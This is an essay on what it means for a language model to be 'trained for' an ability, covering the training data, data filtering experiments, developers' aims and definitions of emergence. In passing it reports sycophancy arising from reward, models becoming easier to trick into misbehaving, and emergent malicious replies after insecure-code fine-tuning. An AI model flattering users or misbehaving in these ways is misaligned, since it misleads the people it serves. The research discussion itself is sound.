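Being good at the tasks in a text is also different from being good at predicting it. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which 60 people read a web page one token at a time and guessed the next token. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. GPT-Neo, with only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't help much, since seven people who each made more than 500 guesses still scored between 26% and 32%.

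Models are trained to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, not just to guess the most likely one, so the researchers ran a second game to estimate the probabilities that people would assign. People again did worse than small models, though this estimate is rougher because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Part of the gap may come from people's unfamiliarity with how the models' vocabulary splits words. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, but that also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people do.

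The result is hard to reconcile with Gwern's view that people predict text better than models and that the remaining gap is largely reasoning and common sense. The players could reason far better than a 125-million-parameter model, but it still beat them. Much of a model's low loss must come from knowing things that people hardly notice, such as how often particular names and phrases occur.

Shlegeris and colleagues begin their study by saying that language models are "not explicitly trained to perform well at natural language tasks", because the loss concerns only the next token. This overlooks how doing many of those tasks well helps a model predict that token. But their experiment shows that a fall in the loss need not reflect progress on any task people care about. A claim that training rewarded a particular ability therefore needs evidence of which predictions that ability improves.

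## Trained for in the data's sense: what the training text contains

Whether a behaviour is trained for in the data's sense depends on what the training text contains. Checking this means searching the text rather than measuring a fall in the loss, and the hard part is deciding what to search for. A page with the exact question and its answer clearly counts, but a model might also learn to answer from similar questions, from a textbook chapter on the method, or by combining information from pages on other subjects.

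### Five grades of exposure

A model's degree of exposure to a test depends on how closely its training text resembles the test. Suppose researchers test a model on "347 + 285 =", where the answer is 632. Each row of the table describes the material closest to this test in a different training text.

| Grade | Closest material in the training text | For "347 + 285 =" |
|---|---|---|
| Test item | The question with its answer | "347 + 285 = 632" |
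| Same task, same form | Other questions of the same kind, written the same way | "512 + 139 = 651" and many others like it |
| Same task, other forms | The same kind of problem in a different format | An invoice for $418 and $276 with a total of $694 |
| Component skills | The steps that the task combines | Sums of one-digit numbers and an explanation of carrying, but no three-digit sums |
| General text | Nothing specific to the task | Novels and news stories that contain numbers but no arithmetic |

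The same training text can give different test questions different grades. There are 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. If the text contains 81,000 of them, chosen at random, then about 10 in every 100 randomly chosen test questions are in the text. For the other 90, the text contains only the same task in the same form. A model that gets 80 of the 100 right must have solved at least about 70 sums that aren't in the text. That rules out pure recall, but it doesn't show that the model could have solved them without training on the 81,000 that are.

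Whether a test question appears in the training text depends on what counts as the same question. A search for the exact characters "347 + 285" would miss "285 + 347 = 632". If sums in either order count as the same question, the share of test questions in the text rises from 10% to about 19%. The search would also miss "632 − 285 = 347", which implies the same answer.

How surprising an ability is depends on how closely the training text resembles the task. Every useful model must handle cases that are not in its training text, so adding two new numbers after training on thousands of similar sums is unremarkable. It would be more surprising if the training text had contained only one-digit sums and an explanation of carrying, and astonishing if it had contained only novels. "The model was never trained on this" could describe any of these cases. When Anthropic argued that Claude Mythos Preview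 could not have remembered security flaws that nobody had known about, it ruled out only that those particular flaws were in the training text.

### Can anyone show that the evidence was absent?

Rogers and Luccioni argue that to prove a property is emergent under Definition 3.5, which concerns missing training data, one must show that the training text contained nothing that could have been the basis for the model's output. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model whose training text is secret. Even for models with public training text, Rogers and Luccioni call such emergence "only a hypothesis (if not wishful thinking)". They knew of no detailed study, and no method, that related the amount and kind of evidence in a training text to a particular output. Until there is one, they think it strange to prefer the explanation that the model didn't learn the ability from data.

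Rogers and Luccioni argue that a newly written test question may still closely resemble an old one, and that nobody has a good way to detect this beyond looking for exact matches. They cite a study of three question-answering datasets in which about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training data, although those datasets are tiny compared with a language model's training text. OpenAI may also have trained on text that was never public, including test questions that researchers had typed into GPT-3. It did not stop using such submissions by default until spring 2023.

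Rogers and Luccioni's main example is a study of GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues, who wrote new test cases, checked them against the public web and concluded that the model had a very advanced theory of mind. At least two later studies concluded the opposite. They also mention that ChatGPT and GPT-4 score higher on older benchmarks than on recently released ones. Leakage of the older questions into the training text would explain this, though the newer benchmarks may simply be harder.

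It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who claim emergence, since language models are built to learn from text. But "could have been the basis" sets no lower limit on what counts as evidence. For example, a model that can add will find it easier to predict the last number in "He was born in 1871 and died at the age of 58, in 1929". If every such sentence counts as evidence for addition, then the text contains evidence for an ability whenever the ability helps to predict some of it. The data sense then becomes the same as the objective sense, and we can't learn anything from searching the text that we couldn't learn from the loss.

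A still broader reading would count any text that contributed to the behaviour through the training updates. The insecure code in the fine-tuning experiments would then be training data for malicious chat replies, even though it contains no chat. On this reading no behaviour could count as "not explicitly trained", because everything a trained model does depends on the text it was trained on. The narrowest reading, which counts only the test item itself, is no better, because it would make all 70 or more of the unseen sums that the model got right emergent.

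A claim that an ability was absent from the training text should therefore name a grade. For example, a search could refute the claim that the text contains no sum of two three-digit numbers in any form. Once the grade is fixed, the data sense and the objective sense can give different answers. If all the sums in a corpus are written in digits, a sum written in words has zero weight in the loss, even though the corpus contains the same task in another form. Exposure at a close grade also doesn't guarantee learning. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models were trained on up to 200,000 solved graphs in exactly the test's format and still chose among the arms at random.

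### The claim about Bengali

In a 2023 dispute over how a Google program learned Bengali, nobody specified the grade. On April 16, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed the program answering questions in Bengali. Correspondent Scott Pelley said it had not been trained to know the language and had "adapted on its own". James Manyika, a Google vice president, told him that with very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali". Quartz repeated the story and wrote that the system had taught itself Bengali.

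BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM, a language model that Google had presented the year before. It also reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, had pointed out that 0.026% of PaLM's training data was in Bengali, according to Google's own paper. PaLM's training text had 780 billion tokens, so if the percentage refers to tokens, PaLM was trained on about 200 million tokens of Bengali, as much as 2,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each.

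Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. A spokesperson, Jason Post, said the model had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had not been trained to translate or to answer questions. Post's claim was only about those tasks, while Pelley had wrongly claimed that PaLM was never trained on Bengali.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had earlier said more specifically that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". That would exclude translation at the first three grades. But *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reports that 43,046 pairs of matching English and Bengali texts had got into PaLM's training data by accident. Software found the pairs, so some may be mistakes, but probably not all of them. Post's statement can still be true if it is about what Google set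 out to teach the model.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to how the ability was described, asking what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Searching the training text can't show where an ability came from unless someone has said what the ability is.

### Removing a subject from the training text

A search of the training text can show that it contains certain material, but not that the material affected the model. To find that out, researchers can remove the material, train a new model on the remaining text and compare the two models.

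In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training text to remove biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more specialised text.

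The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous topics. Guessing at random among the four options gets 25% right, but always picking the longest answer gets 46%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer separately.

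On this second version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense did not decline overall. So at this scale, the models' knowledge of the subject depended on the deleted documents.

The experiment doesn't show which of the deleted documents mattered. A filter that deletes every document with two suspicious terms removes statements of the answers, but also a lot of harmless background. In terms of the grades, it may have removed the test items, the same task and some of the component skills at once. The researchers removed too much on purpose, which makes sense for a safety measure.

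The filtered models also did well on 1,000 questions that each came with the abstract of a scientific paper containing the answer. They had never learned the facts, but they could still find them in the abstract. The prompt can therefore substitute for the deleted text, and an experimenter who supplies helpful material in the prompt is no longer testing what the model learned in training.

The filter targets knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering would work as well for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Two other groups filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small part of the training text, whereas a tendency doesn't require precise knowledge. They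 acknowledge that this is speculation, but it agrees with the experiments on insecure code, in which models produced malicious conversation without any examples of it in the fine-tuning data.

### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

A model that fails a test may lack the knowledge or may have it but not use it. To tell these apart, O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with a model trained on the full text and then put through circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Before any further training, filtering and circuit breaking produced similar scores.

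The researchers then trained both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to the subject. The scores of the model with circuit breaking quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since both kinds were trained on the same articles, the articles can't have taught the answers, so the model with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge already.

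As a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific writing about the subject, for up to 10,000 updates. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training methods. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 updates is still not very many, and that anyone who can run 100 can probably run more. Filtering a subject out of the original training text doesn't stop a model from learning it later.

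How quickly a model learns a task during fine-tuning could also help to identify its earlier grade of exposure to that task. Suppose that researchers deleted all three-digit sums from a training text, trained a model on the rest, and then fine-tuned it on three-digit sums. If it needed only 50 examples, it had probably already learned to add single digits and carry, and only had to combine those skills. A model that needed a million examples probably lacked those skills too. Because fine-tuning exposes the model to three-digit sums, researchers have to test it before and after.

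A higher test score after training on some text doesn't prove that the text contained the knowledge being tested. In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents to make them wrong, then trained models on the result, hoping to replace any remaining knowledge with errors. This training often raised the scores of filtered models, though the false documents can hardly have taught them the correct answers. The researchers suspect that text with the vocabulary of biology made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

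### Removing tokens instead of documents

Classifying training text by whole documents is imprecise. The largest GPT-2 model learned some French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either keep these quotations or remove a lot of English with them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens to remove medicine while trying to preserve biology. They used an automatic classifier to mark the medical tokens in a collection of educational web pages, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

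Rathi and Radford treated the marked tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still read the medical tokens as context, but its predictions of them didn't count towards the loss. With removal, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. Loss masking comes close to separating the data sense from the objective sense, since the text still contains medicine but training no longer rewards the model for predicting it. The separation isn't complete, because a medical word can help to predict the ordinary words after it, so training may still reward learning something about what it means. Rathi and Radford recognised that masking might let a model form useful representations of the medical tokens, whereas removal prevents this but makes the context less coherent.

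The largest model trained with token removal had a reported 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning that it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering by document gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. The figure of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 870 times as much computing power as the smallest one described. This estimate assumes that the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, so that computing power grows roughly with the square of model size.

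Filtering also had a large effect on other measurements. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Another language model judged the token-filtered models' answers to consumers' health questions to be correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Multiple-choice scores on biology and other subjects did not noticeably decline.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering the training data had a larger effect on larger models, even though larger models might be expected to learn more from the text the filter misses. The filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but the unfiltered ones improved faster, so the gap between them widened. Mistakes by the classifier made filtering less effective, though a stricter setting, which also removes more harmless text, could make up for much of this.

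Leaks can still mislead researchers who filter the training text. Briakou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on text from which they had removed all the non-English material they could detect, and it could still translate into English from languages that use the Latin alphabet. The filter may have missed some foreign text, which would be a leak, or the languages' resemblance to English may have helped, which would make English a substitute source. The result alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

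Results for medicine may also not carry over to arithmetic. A model that has never read about a drug can't work out its side effects from general biology, so removing the pages that mention them removes the knowledge. But a model that can add single digits and carry might work out 347 + 285 without having seen any three-digit sum. Removing three-digit sums could therefore have little effect on its scores, which would show that component skills were enough. The experiment would be hard to do properly, because the filter would have to find sums in invoices, sports results and population tables as well as in arithmetic books.

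### A model trained on text from before 1931

Researchers can train a model only on text older than the subject, instead of searching for everything to remove. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Digital computers and programming languages did not exist then, so the researchers could ask whether a model can learn to program without having read any code.

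They used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises. Each prompt contained several randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the exercise. Each model had 100 attempts at each exercise, and the researchers counted the exercises it solved at least once. They tested such models in several sizes and compared each with a "modern twin" that had the same architecture but was trained on web pages, which include code.

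The historical models did far worse than their twins, although they slowly improved with size. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places through the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus.

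Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. It may, since the exercise requires a minus sign in that place. But a model with only a 3% chance of making the right change on each attempt has a 95% chance of producing the correct program at least once in 100 attempts. Comparing how often the model made this change with how often it made other one-character changes would show whether it was more than a lucky guess.

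If the filtering succeeded, this model's training text contained neither the exercises nor any other programming. It could still contain text at the grade of component skills, such as algebra, logical instructions and explanations of ciphers, which are far older than computers. The rest came from the examples in the prompt. The result is evidence that a model can do a little programming with no exposure above that grade, as long as it gets a few examples when it is tested. The much better results of the twins suggest that most of a modern model's ability at these exercises depends on having read code.

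This is closer to what Rogers and Luccioni asked for in 2024 than anything they could cite at the time, but it does not prove that something is absent from the training text. Levine and colleagues describe models of this type as "contamination-free by construction", but they also report some contamination. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws he had signed. The larger model can give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training text through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books.

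How much these leaks matter depends on the subject. An editor who writes a new introduction to an old novel is much more likely to mention the war than to include a Python function, so knowledge of Roosevelt doesn't imply knowledge of programming. But a misdated document could contain anything. The researchers also checked for leaks more broadly by measuring how probable the model rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It rated events after 1930 as less probable than earlier ones, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. This suggests that the leaks were limited, but an average over thousands of events can't rule out a few pages of code.

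Part of the gap between the historical model and its modern twin may come from transcription errors rather than from subjects missing in the historical texts. Software had to transcribe every historical text from paper, and it makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on general knowledge.

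A date limit on training text can exclude only what nobody had written about before the cutoff. It can exclude Python, but not three-digit addition, which people have been doing for centuries. The historical model did about as well as its twin on tests of numeracy and basic language understanding, which is not surprising given what was in print before 1931. To learn whether a model can add without having seen sums, researchers would have to remove sums from its training text.

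The conversational version of the model is a poor test of what happens when something is absent from the training text, for another reason. Levine and colleagues built its first training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. But they then used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold conversations with it that became training data. They admit that this gave it some modern habits. An earlier version had started to answer in numbered lists.

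### Tracing an answer back to the text

Removal and date limits require training a new model, which is expensive. Tracing starts from an existing model and a particular answer, and estimates which training passages contributed to it. Earlier, the product of two gradients gave the effect of one update on the score of an unrelated prompt. Influence functions, a common tool for tracing, extend this to the finished model. If s(e) is the score that the model gives to an answer e, and ℓ(t) the loss on a training passage t, the influence of t on e is approximately

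$$I(t,e) = -\,\nabla s(e)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(t)$$

H is a matrix that describes how the slope of the total training loss changes as the parameters change. Its inverse accounts for the rest of the training text, which constrains some parameter changes more than others. A positive influence means that giving the passage slightly more weight in training would have raised the answer's score. H is too large to compute exactly for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers use approximations.

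*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites a study by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated influence separately for each token and found that it could vary greatly within one document, so a few words may matter even if the text around them doesn't. This finding was part of Rathi and Radford's reason for filtering tokens.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes models' reasoning to procedural knowledge, which they learn from pretraining text that demonstrates how to do something. For "347 + 285 =", such text might be a page that explains carrying with other numbers, or a worked solution to a different sum. If that is right, a search for "347 + 285" would miss most of the relevant training text, and someone who found no match could conclude that the model had no relevant exposure even though the text explained the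 method many times.

Tracing is weakest when the training text contains many similar examples. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 worked sums to learn addition, and the text contains 10,000. Deleting any one of them makes no difference, so each has almost no influence. But if researchers deleted 9,001, the model would fail to learn to add. Influence scores can therefore all be close to zero even when the text is full of examples. Tracing can suggest which kinds of passage to remove, but researchers still have to train a model without those passages to find out whether the ability depends on them.

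## Trained for in the designers' sense: what developers aimed at and expected

Even reading all of a model's training text wouldn't reveal what its developers wanted. The text might include chess games because an engineer wanted the model to play chess, or because a program copied a website that happened to contain some. The designers' sense concerns the developers' aims, so the evidence has to come from what they planned, measured and decided.

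### Four facts behind the word "intended"

"The developers intended this ability" can mean at least four things:

- They aimed at it, which means that they made some choice in order to produce it.
- They measured it and used the scores to choose between datasets or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).
- They foresaw it.
- They knew that the training text contained relevant material.

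Imagine a company that trains a cookery assistant on a collection of cookbooks and a copy of many food websites. The finished model can do everything in this table:

| Ability | Aimed at it | Used its score to choose | Foresaw it | Knew of relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing recipes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solving arithmetic problems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusting recipes for high altitude | Yes | No | No | No |
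| Identifying wild mushrooms | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Translating French menus | No | No | No | Yes |
| Playing chess | No | No | No | No |

The engineers don't value arithmetic for its own sake. But arithmetic problems are quick to mark, and checkpoints that do well on them tend to write better recipes, so the company releases the checkpoint with the highest arithmetic score. It paid for a larger model partly in the hope that the model would work out altitude adjustments, though the engineers doubted it would and knew of no page about them. They fully expected the model to identify wild mushrooms, because several of the websites cover foraging, but would have preferred that it couldn't, because mistakes can kill. They included French cookbooks without thinking that the model might learn to translate. The model learned chess from an off-topic forum thread.

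The company could truthfully say that it never set out to produce an arithmetic solver, but that would be misleading. If the scores of ten checkpoints follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of them will on average score about 3 points above the mean. Some of that gain may be luck on the test, but the rest is a real improvement, even though no update used the test problems. Selecting a checkpoint this way is closer to Sober's toy than ordinary training is, because it picks one model from ten that actually exist.

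Developers change a model through their choices of data and checkpoints. Foreseeing an ability, or knowing that the training data contains relevant text, affects the model only if they act on it. Rogers and Luccioni's Definition 3.6 counts a property as emergent if the developers hadn't noticed it, so the definition concerns only the developers' beliefs.

A developer's aims affect a model only through the choices they lead to. Two companies could run the same program on the same text with the same random numbers and get identical models. If only one company wanted a chess player, chess was trained for in the designers' sense in its model but not in the other, and no test of the two models could reveal the difference.

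### From GPT-3 to Codex

OpenAI's researchers found early on that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from docstrings, the short descriptions at the start of a function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) calls this exciting because "GPT-3 was not explicitly trained for code generation."

The remark makes most sense as a claim about aims, that OpenAI had not chosen GPT-3's data or objective in order to get programs. The researchers can't have meant that the training text lacked code, because in the same introduction they attribute the programming abilities of language models to the code in large datasets. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) likewise explains the abilities of GPT-3's generation by the presence of code with specifications in the training data. The researchers' excitement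 suggests that they hadn't foreseen the ability either, though the paper has 58 authors and some may have expected it.

OpenAI then made programming an aim. The researchers collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They removed files that looked machine-generated or oddly formatted, which left 159 gigabytes, and fine-tuned GPT models on 100 billion tokens to produce Codex. To measure how well Codex could program, they wrote the 164 problems of HumanEval by hand, because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed a set of tests, which averaged 7.7 per problem.

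| Model | Parameters | Code in training | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | Some, but not an aim | 0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% of the dataset | 11.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | Fine-tuned on Python | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | Fine-tuned on Python | 28.8% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | Fine-tuned again on correct standalone functions | 37.7% |

The ability that excited the researchers was so weak that GPT-3 solved none of the problems. GPT-J, from outside OpenAI, did much better with half as many parameters as the 12-billion-parameter GPT. This is probably because it was trained on The Pile, a dataset whose compilers had included a good deal of GitHub code, though the two models' training also differed in other ways. The people who choose the data may not be the people who train the model on it, as with GPT-J, so "the developers" can be ambiguous.

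The researchers fine-tuned Codex-S on standalone functions to make it better at writing them. This extra training closely matched HumanEval, which tests models on writing such functions.

Chen and colleagues expected starting from a GPT model to help, because Codex has to understand instructions in English. To their surprise, models that started from GPT learned faster but ended up no better than models that started from scratch, perhaps because there was so much Python to learn from. GPT-3's accidental programming ability may have inspired the project but seems to have contributed little to Codex's final scores.

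### How developers bring an ability into the training

Codex was a separate model for programming. Developers can also aim at an ability while they train a general-purpose model, and one way is to adjust the mix of sources. Let m_k be the share of the training text that comes from source k, and L_k the loss on that source. Then

$$L(\theta) = \sum_k m_k L_k(\theta), \qquad m^* = \arg\max_m \, S\big(\hat\theta(m)\big)$$

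Here θ̂(m) stands for the parameters that training reaches with the mix m, and S for the score on some benchmark. Training lowers the loss for a given mix, and the developers choose the mix whose model scores best. They would compare a few mixes on small models before training a large one. The gradients are not computed from the benchmark score, but the score affects them through the choice of mix.

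With invented figures, a comparison of three mixes might look like this:

| Share of code | Loss on ordinary prose (nats) | Programming score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.50 | 4% | 11% |
| 8% | 2.51 | 15% | 16% |
| 20% | 2.54 | 24% | 18% |

Developers who choose a mix by its programming score will pick the last one, which has the highest loss on prose. They will also get the best arithmetic, though they didn't aim for it or look at its score. This is selection for programming, and the selection of arithmetic is a side effect.

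Developers' aims can change what the objective rewards by changing how often a skill is needed. When developers raise the share of code in the training data from 1% to 8%, every skill that only code requires comes up eight times as often. If a skill's gain stays the same, it lowers the overall loss eight times as much as before.

Developers can also change the mix during pretraining and keep carefully chosen text for the end. If mathematics makes up 1% of the text for the first 95% of training and 30% for the rest, it makes up only about 2.5% of the text overall. Anyone who saw only the overall figure would badly underestimate how much the developers cared about mathematics.

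Synthetic data, which a language model writes on request, is stronger evidence of what developers aimed at. A model won't normally produce millions of worked sums unless someone asks for them, and the request shows what that person wanted. A model trained on the text may still learn things nobody requested, as the pre-1931 model did when it picked up numbered lists from modern chatbots.

In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Bowman (2023) points out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that this lets developers train a model to give helpful answers without anyone demonstrating them. Developers can therefore train for an ability, in the designers' sense, even when the training text contains no examples of it.

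However, rewards don't always match developers' aims. Bowman describes sycophancy, in which models answer subjective questions in ways that flatter the user's stated beliefs. If the people who score the answers like to hear their own opinions, agreeing with them raises the reward. The post-training objective then trains for sycophancy, though the developers wanted only helpful answers.

### Play-Doh and WD-40

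*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) responds to the claim that a language model is just a next-token predictor, whatever its abilities. It argues that whether this is true depends on how the developers went on to improve the model. The paper adopts an account on which a thing's function is what people designed it to do, and that function can change.

Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and the manufacturer then coloured it, made moulds for it and sold it as a toy. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues see no good evidence that the company has changed the formula to make it lubricate better. They conclude that Play-Doh is a toy, whereas WD-40 is a water displacer that people happen to use as a lubricant. A new use changes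 a product's function only if someone also optimises the product for that use.

They apply the same reasoning to language models. Pretraining makes a model a next-word predictor, not merely a machine that multiplies numbers, because training adjusts it to predict words. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then adjust it to answer questions, give advice and tell jokes, so these become functions too, much as Play-Doh was first sold as wallpaper cleaner and later became a toy.

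So a purely pretrained model would be like WD-40. People found that GPT-3 could write simple programs, but nobody had adjusted it to do so, and its function was still to predict text. Codex, by contrast, was developed for programming, but this did not change GPT-3's function, just as the release of WD-40 BIKE did not change the original WD-40.

This works for a base model whose developers cared only about the loss. But if they chose its training mix based on programming scores, as in the example above, they were already optimising it for a use before any post-training began. GPT-2 is an intermediate case, because its researchers hoped it would learn many tasks but trained it on web pages that they hadn't selected for any particular task.

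Function also has little to do with how well something works. WD-40 loosens a rusty bolt whether or not the company optimised it for bolts. On this account, two identical models with different histories can have different functions, but they will get the same sums right.

Grzankowski and colleagues have a second argument, which is about explanation and also applies to base models. One model can tell us who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg, while another gives good baking advice but can't answer questions about baseball. Both predict tokens, so that fact alone can't explain the difference. They think we also need to refer to the networks of associations a model has learned. They compare explaining models only by token prediction to the view in biology that only genes matter in evolution, which overlooks how genes work together in a genome and how whole organisms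 interact with the world.

They are right that "it predicts the next token" explains very little about a particular model. But the obvious explanation of the baseball example is that one model was trained on text about baseball and the other on text about baking. That is a fact about the data, and it would still be true if the developers had picked the texts at random.

### What Anthropic aimed at and what it measured

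Anthropic's "We did not explicitly train" statement about Claude Mythos Preview is about the company's aims, but the same technical account has evidence about the other three facts.

Anthropic had been measuring such abilities. Carlini and colleagues write that it regularly ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale. The top step is complete control over what the program does next. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, caused one crash at the third step and none above it. Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten targets.

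Developers can track an ability without selecting for it. If the scores were used only in a risk assessment, they had no effect on the model. But if they helped to decide which checkpoint to release or which data to use, Anthropic's training favoured hacking in the same way that the cookery company's favoured arithmetic. The statement would still be true if "train" refers only to the updates, but it would leave out the important fact that the scores influenced those decisions.

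It is less clear how far Anthropic foresaw these abilities. The previous month, it had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In one test, the models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The jump seems to have been larger than Anthropic expected. But Anthropic grades its models on a scale that ends in complete control, so it must have thought that a model might reach that level. The British government's AI Security Institute, which has tracked these abilities since 2023, reported that cyber performance was already improving rapidly before Mythos Preview. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. An outside observer could have predicted that the next model would be better,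 though not by how much.

The account also implies that Anthropic knew, or at least suspected, that the training text contained relevant material. Carlini and colleagues prefer to test the model on undiscovered flaws partly because it might have memorized the solutions to known ones. That is a concern only if the training text may include write-ups of known flaws.

They explain the abilities by saying that the same improvements make a model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. This is plausible, since both tasks require finding where a program doesn't do what its author meant. One of the flaws they describe, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The code checked the end of a range of numbers but not the start. This was usually harmless, but together with a second mistake it let an attacker crash the machine. A programmer who could repair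 this would have to understand how the two mistakes combine, which is also much of what an attacker needs to know. So Anthropic could aim at better programming while foreseeing better hacking that it didn't want, as the cookery company foresaw the mushrooms. The phrase "We did not explicitly train" covers only what Anthropic aimed at, not what it expected.

### Surprise as a test of emergence

Developers can often predict a model's overall performance but not its specific abilities. Bowman reports that OpenAI forecast an overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of its resources. But he also compares training a larger model to "buying a mystery box". GPT-3 had been widely available for several months before anyone, including OpenAI, knew that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning.

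Some researchers have made this kind of surprise part of the definition of emergence. In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test for their own field, which studies lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots. They were unhappy that colleagues called almost anything unexpected "emergent". Their test has three conditions:

- **Design:** a designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language L₁.
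- **Observation:** an observer who is fully aware of the design describes the system's overall behaviour, in a different language L₂.
- **Surprise:** the causal link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One of their examples is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely. The rules cover only single cells and turns, and even someone who knows them fully is surprised by the highway. By contrast, Ronald and colleagues deny that a robot's wall-following is emergent when its designer gave it one behaviour for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles, because anyone who knows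 about both can easily work out what the robot will do.

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) applied the test to neural networks that recognise handwriting. They argue that the observer may know every connection and parameter and still be unable to explain fully why the network recognises characters it has never processed. They conclude that such networks display emergent behaviour. A language model would pass the test for the same reason, since addition and French do not appear in a description of its parameters.

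The second condition is harder to meet for a language model. The rules for Langton's ant take two sentences, but the design of a language model includes the choice of its training text, which can run to ten trillion tokens that nobody has read in full. An ability may surprise us because the link between text and ability is hard to follow, or because we don't know what is in the text. Only the first kind of surprise would count under the test. Much of the surprise at PaLM's Bengali was of the second kind, and it faded when people learned that Google had trained the model on Bengali.

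The best-known objection is that surprise fades even when the system stays the same. Ronald and colleagues raise it themselves, using the example of simulated birds that follow three simple steering rules and form a flock, which parts around an obstacle and rejoins. They write that this was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but that computer animators now use the technique so widely that it may no longer count as one. Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, find this unacceptable in a scientific concept. Their example is the glider, a pattern that moves across the grid in a simple simulation called the Game of Life. If emergence required surprise, gliders would be emergent only the first time we saw them, and not even then if someone had told us to expect them.

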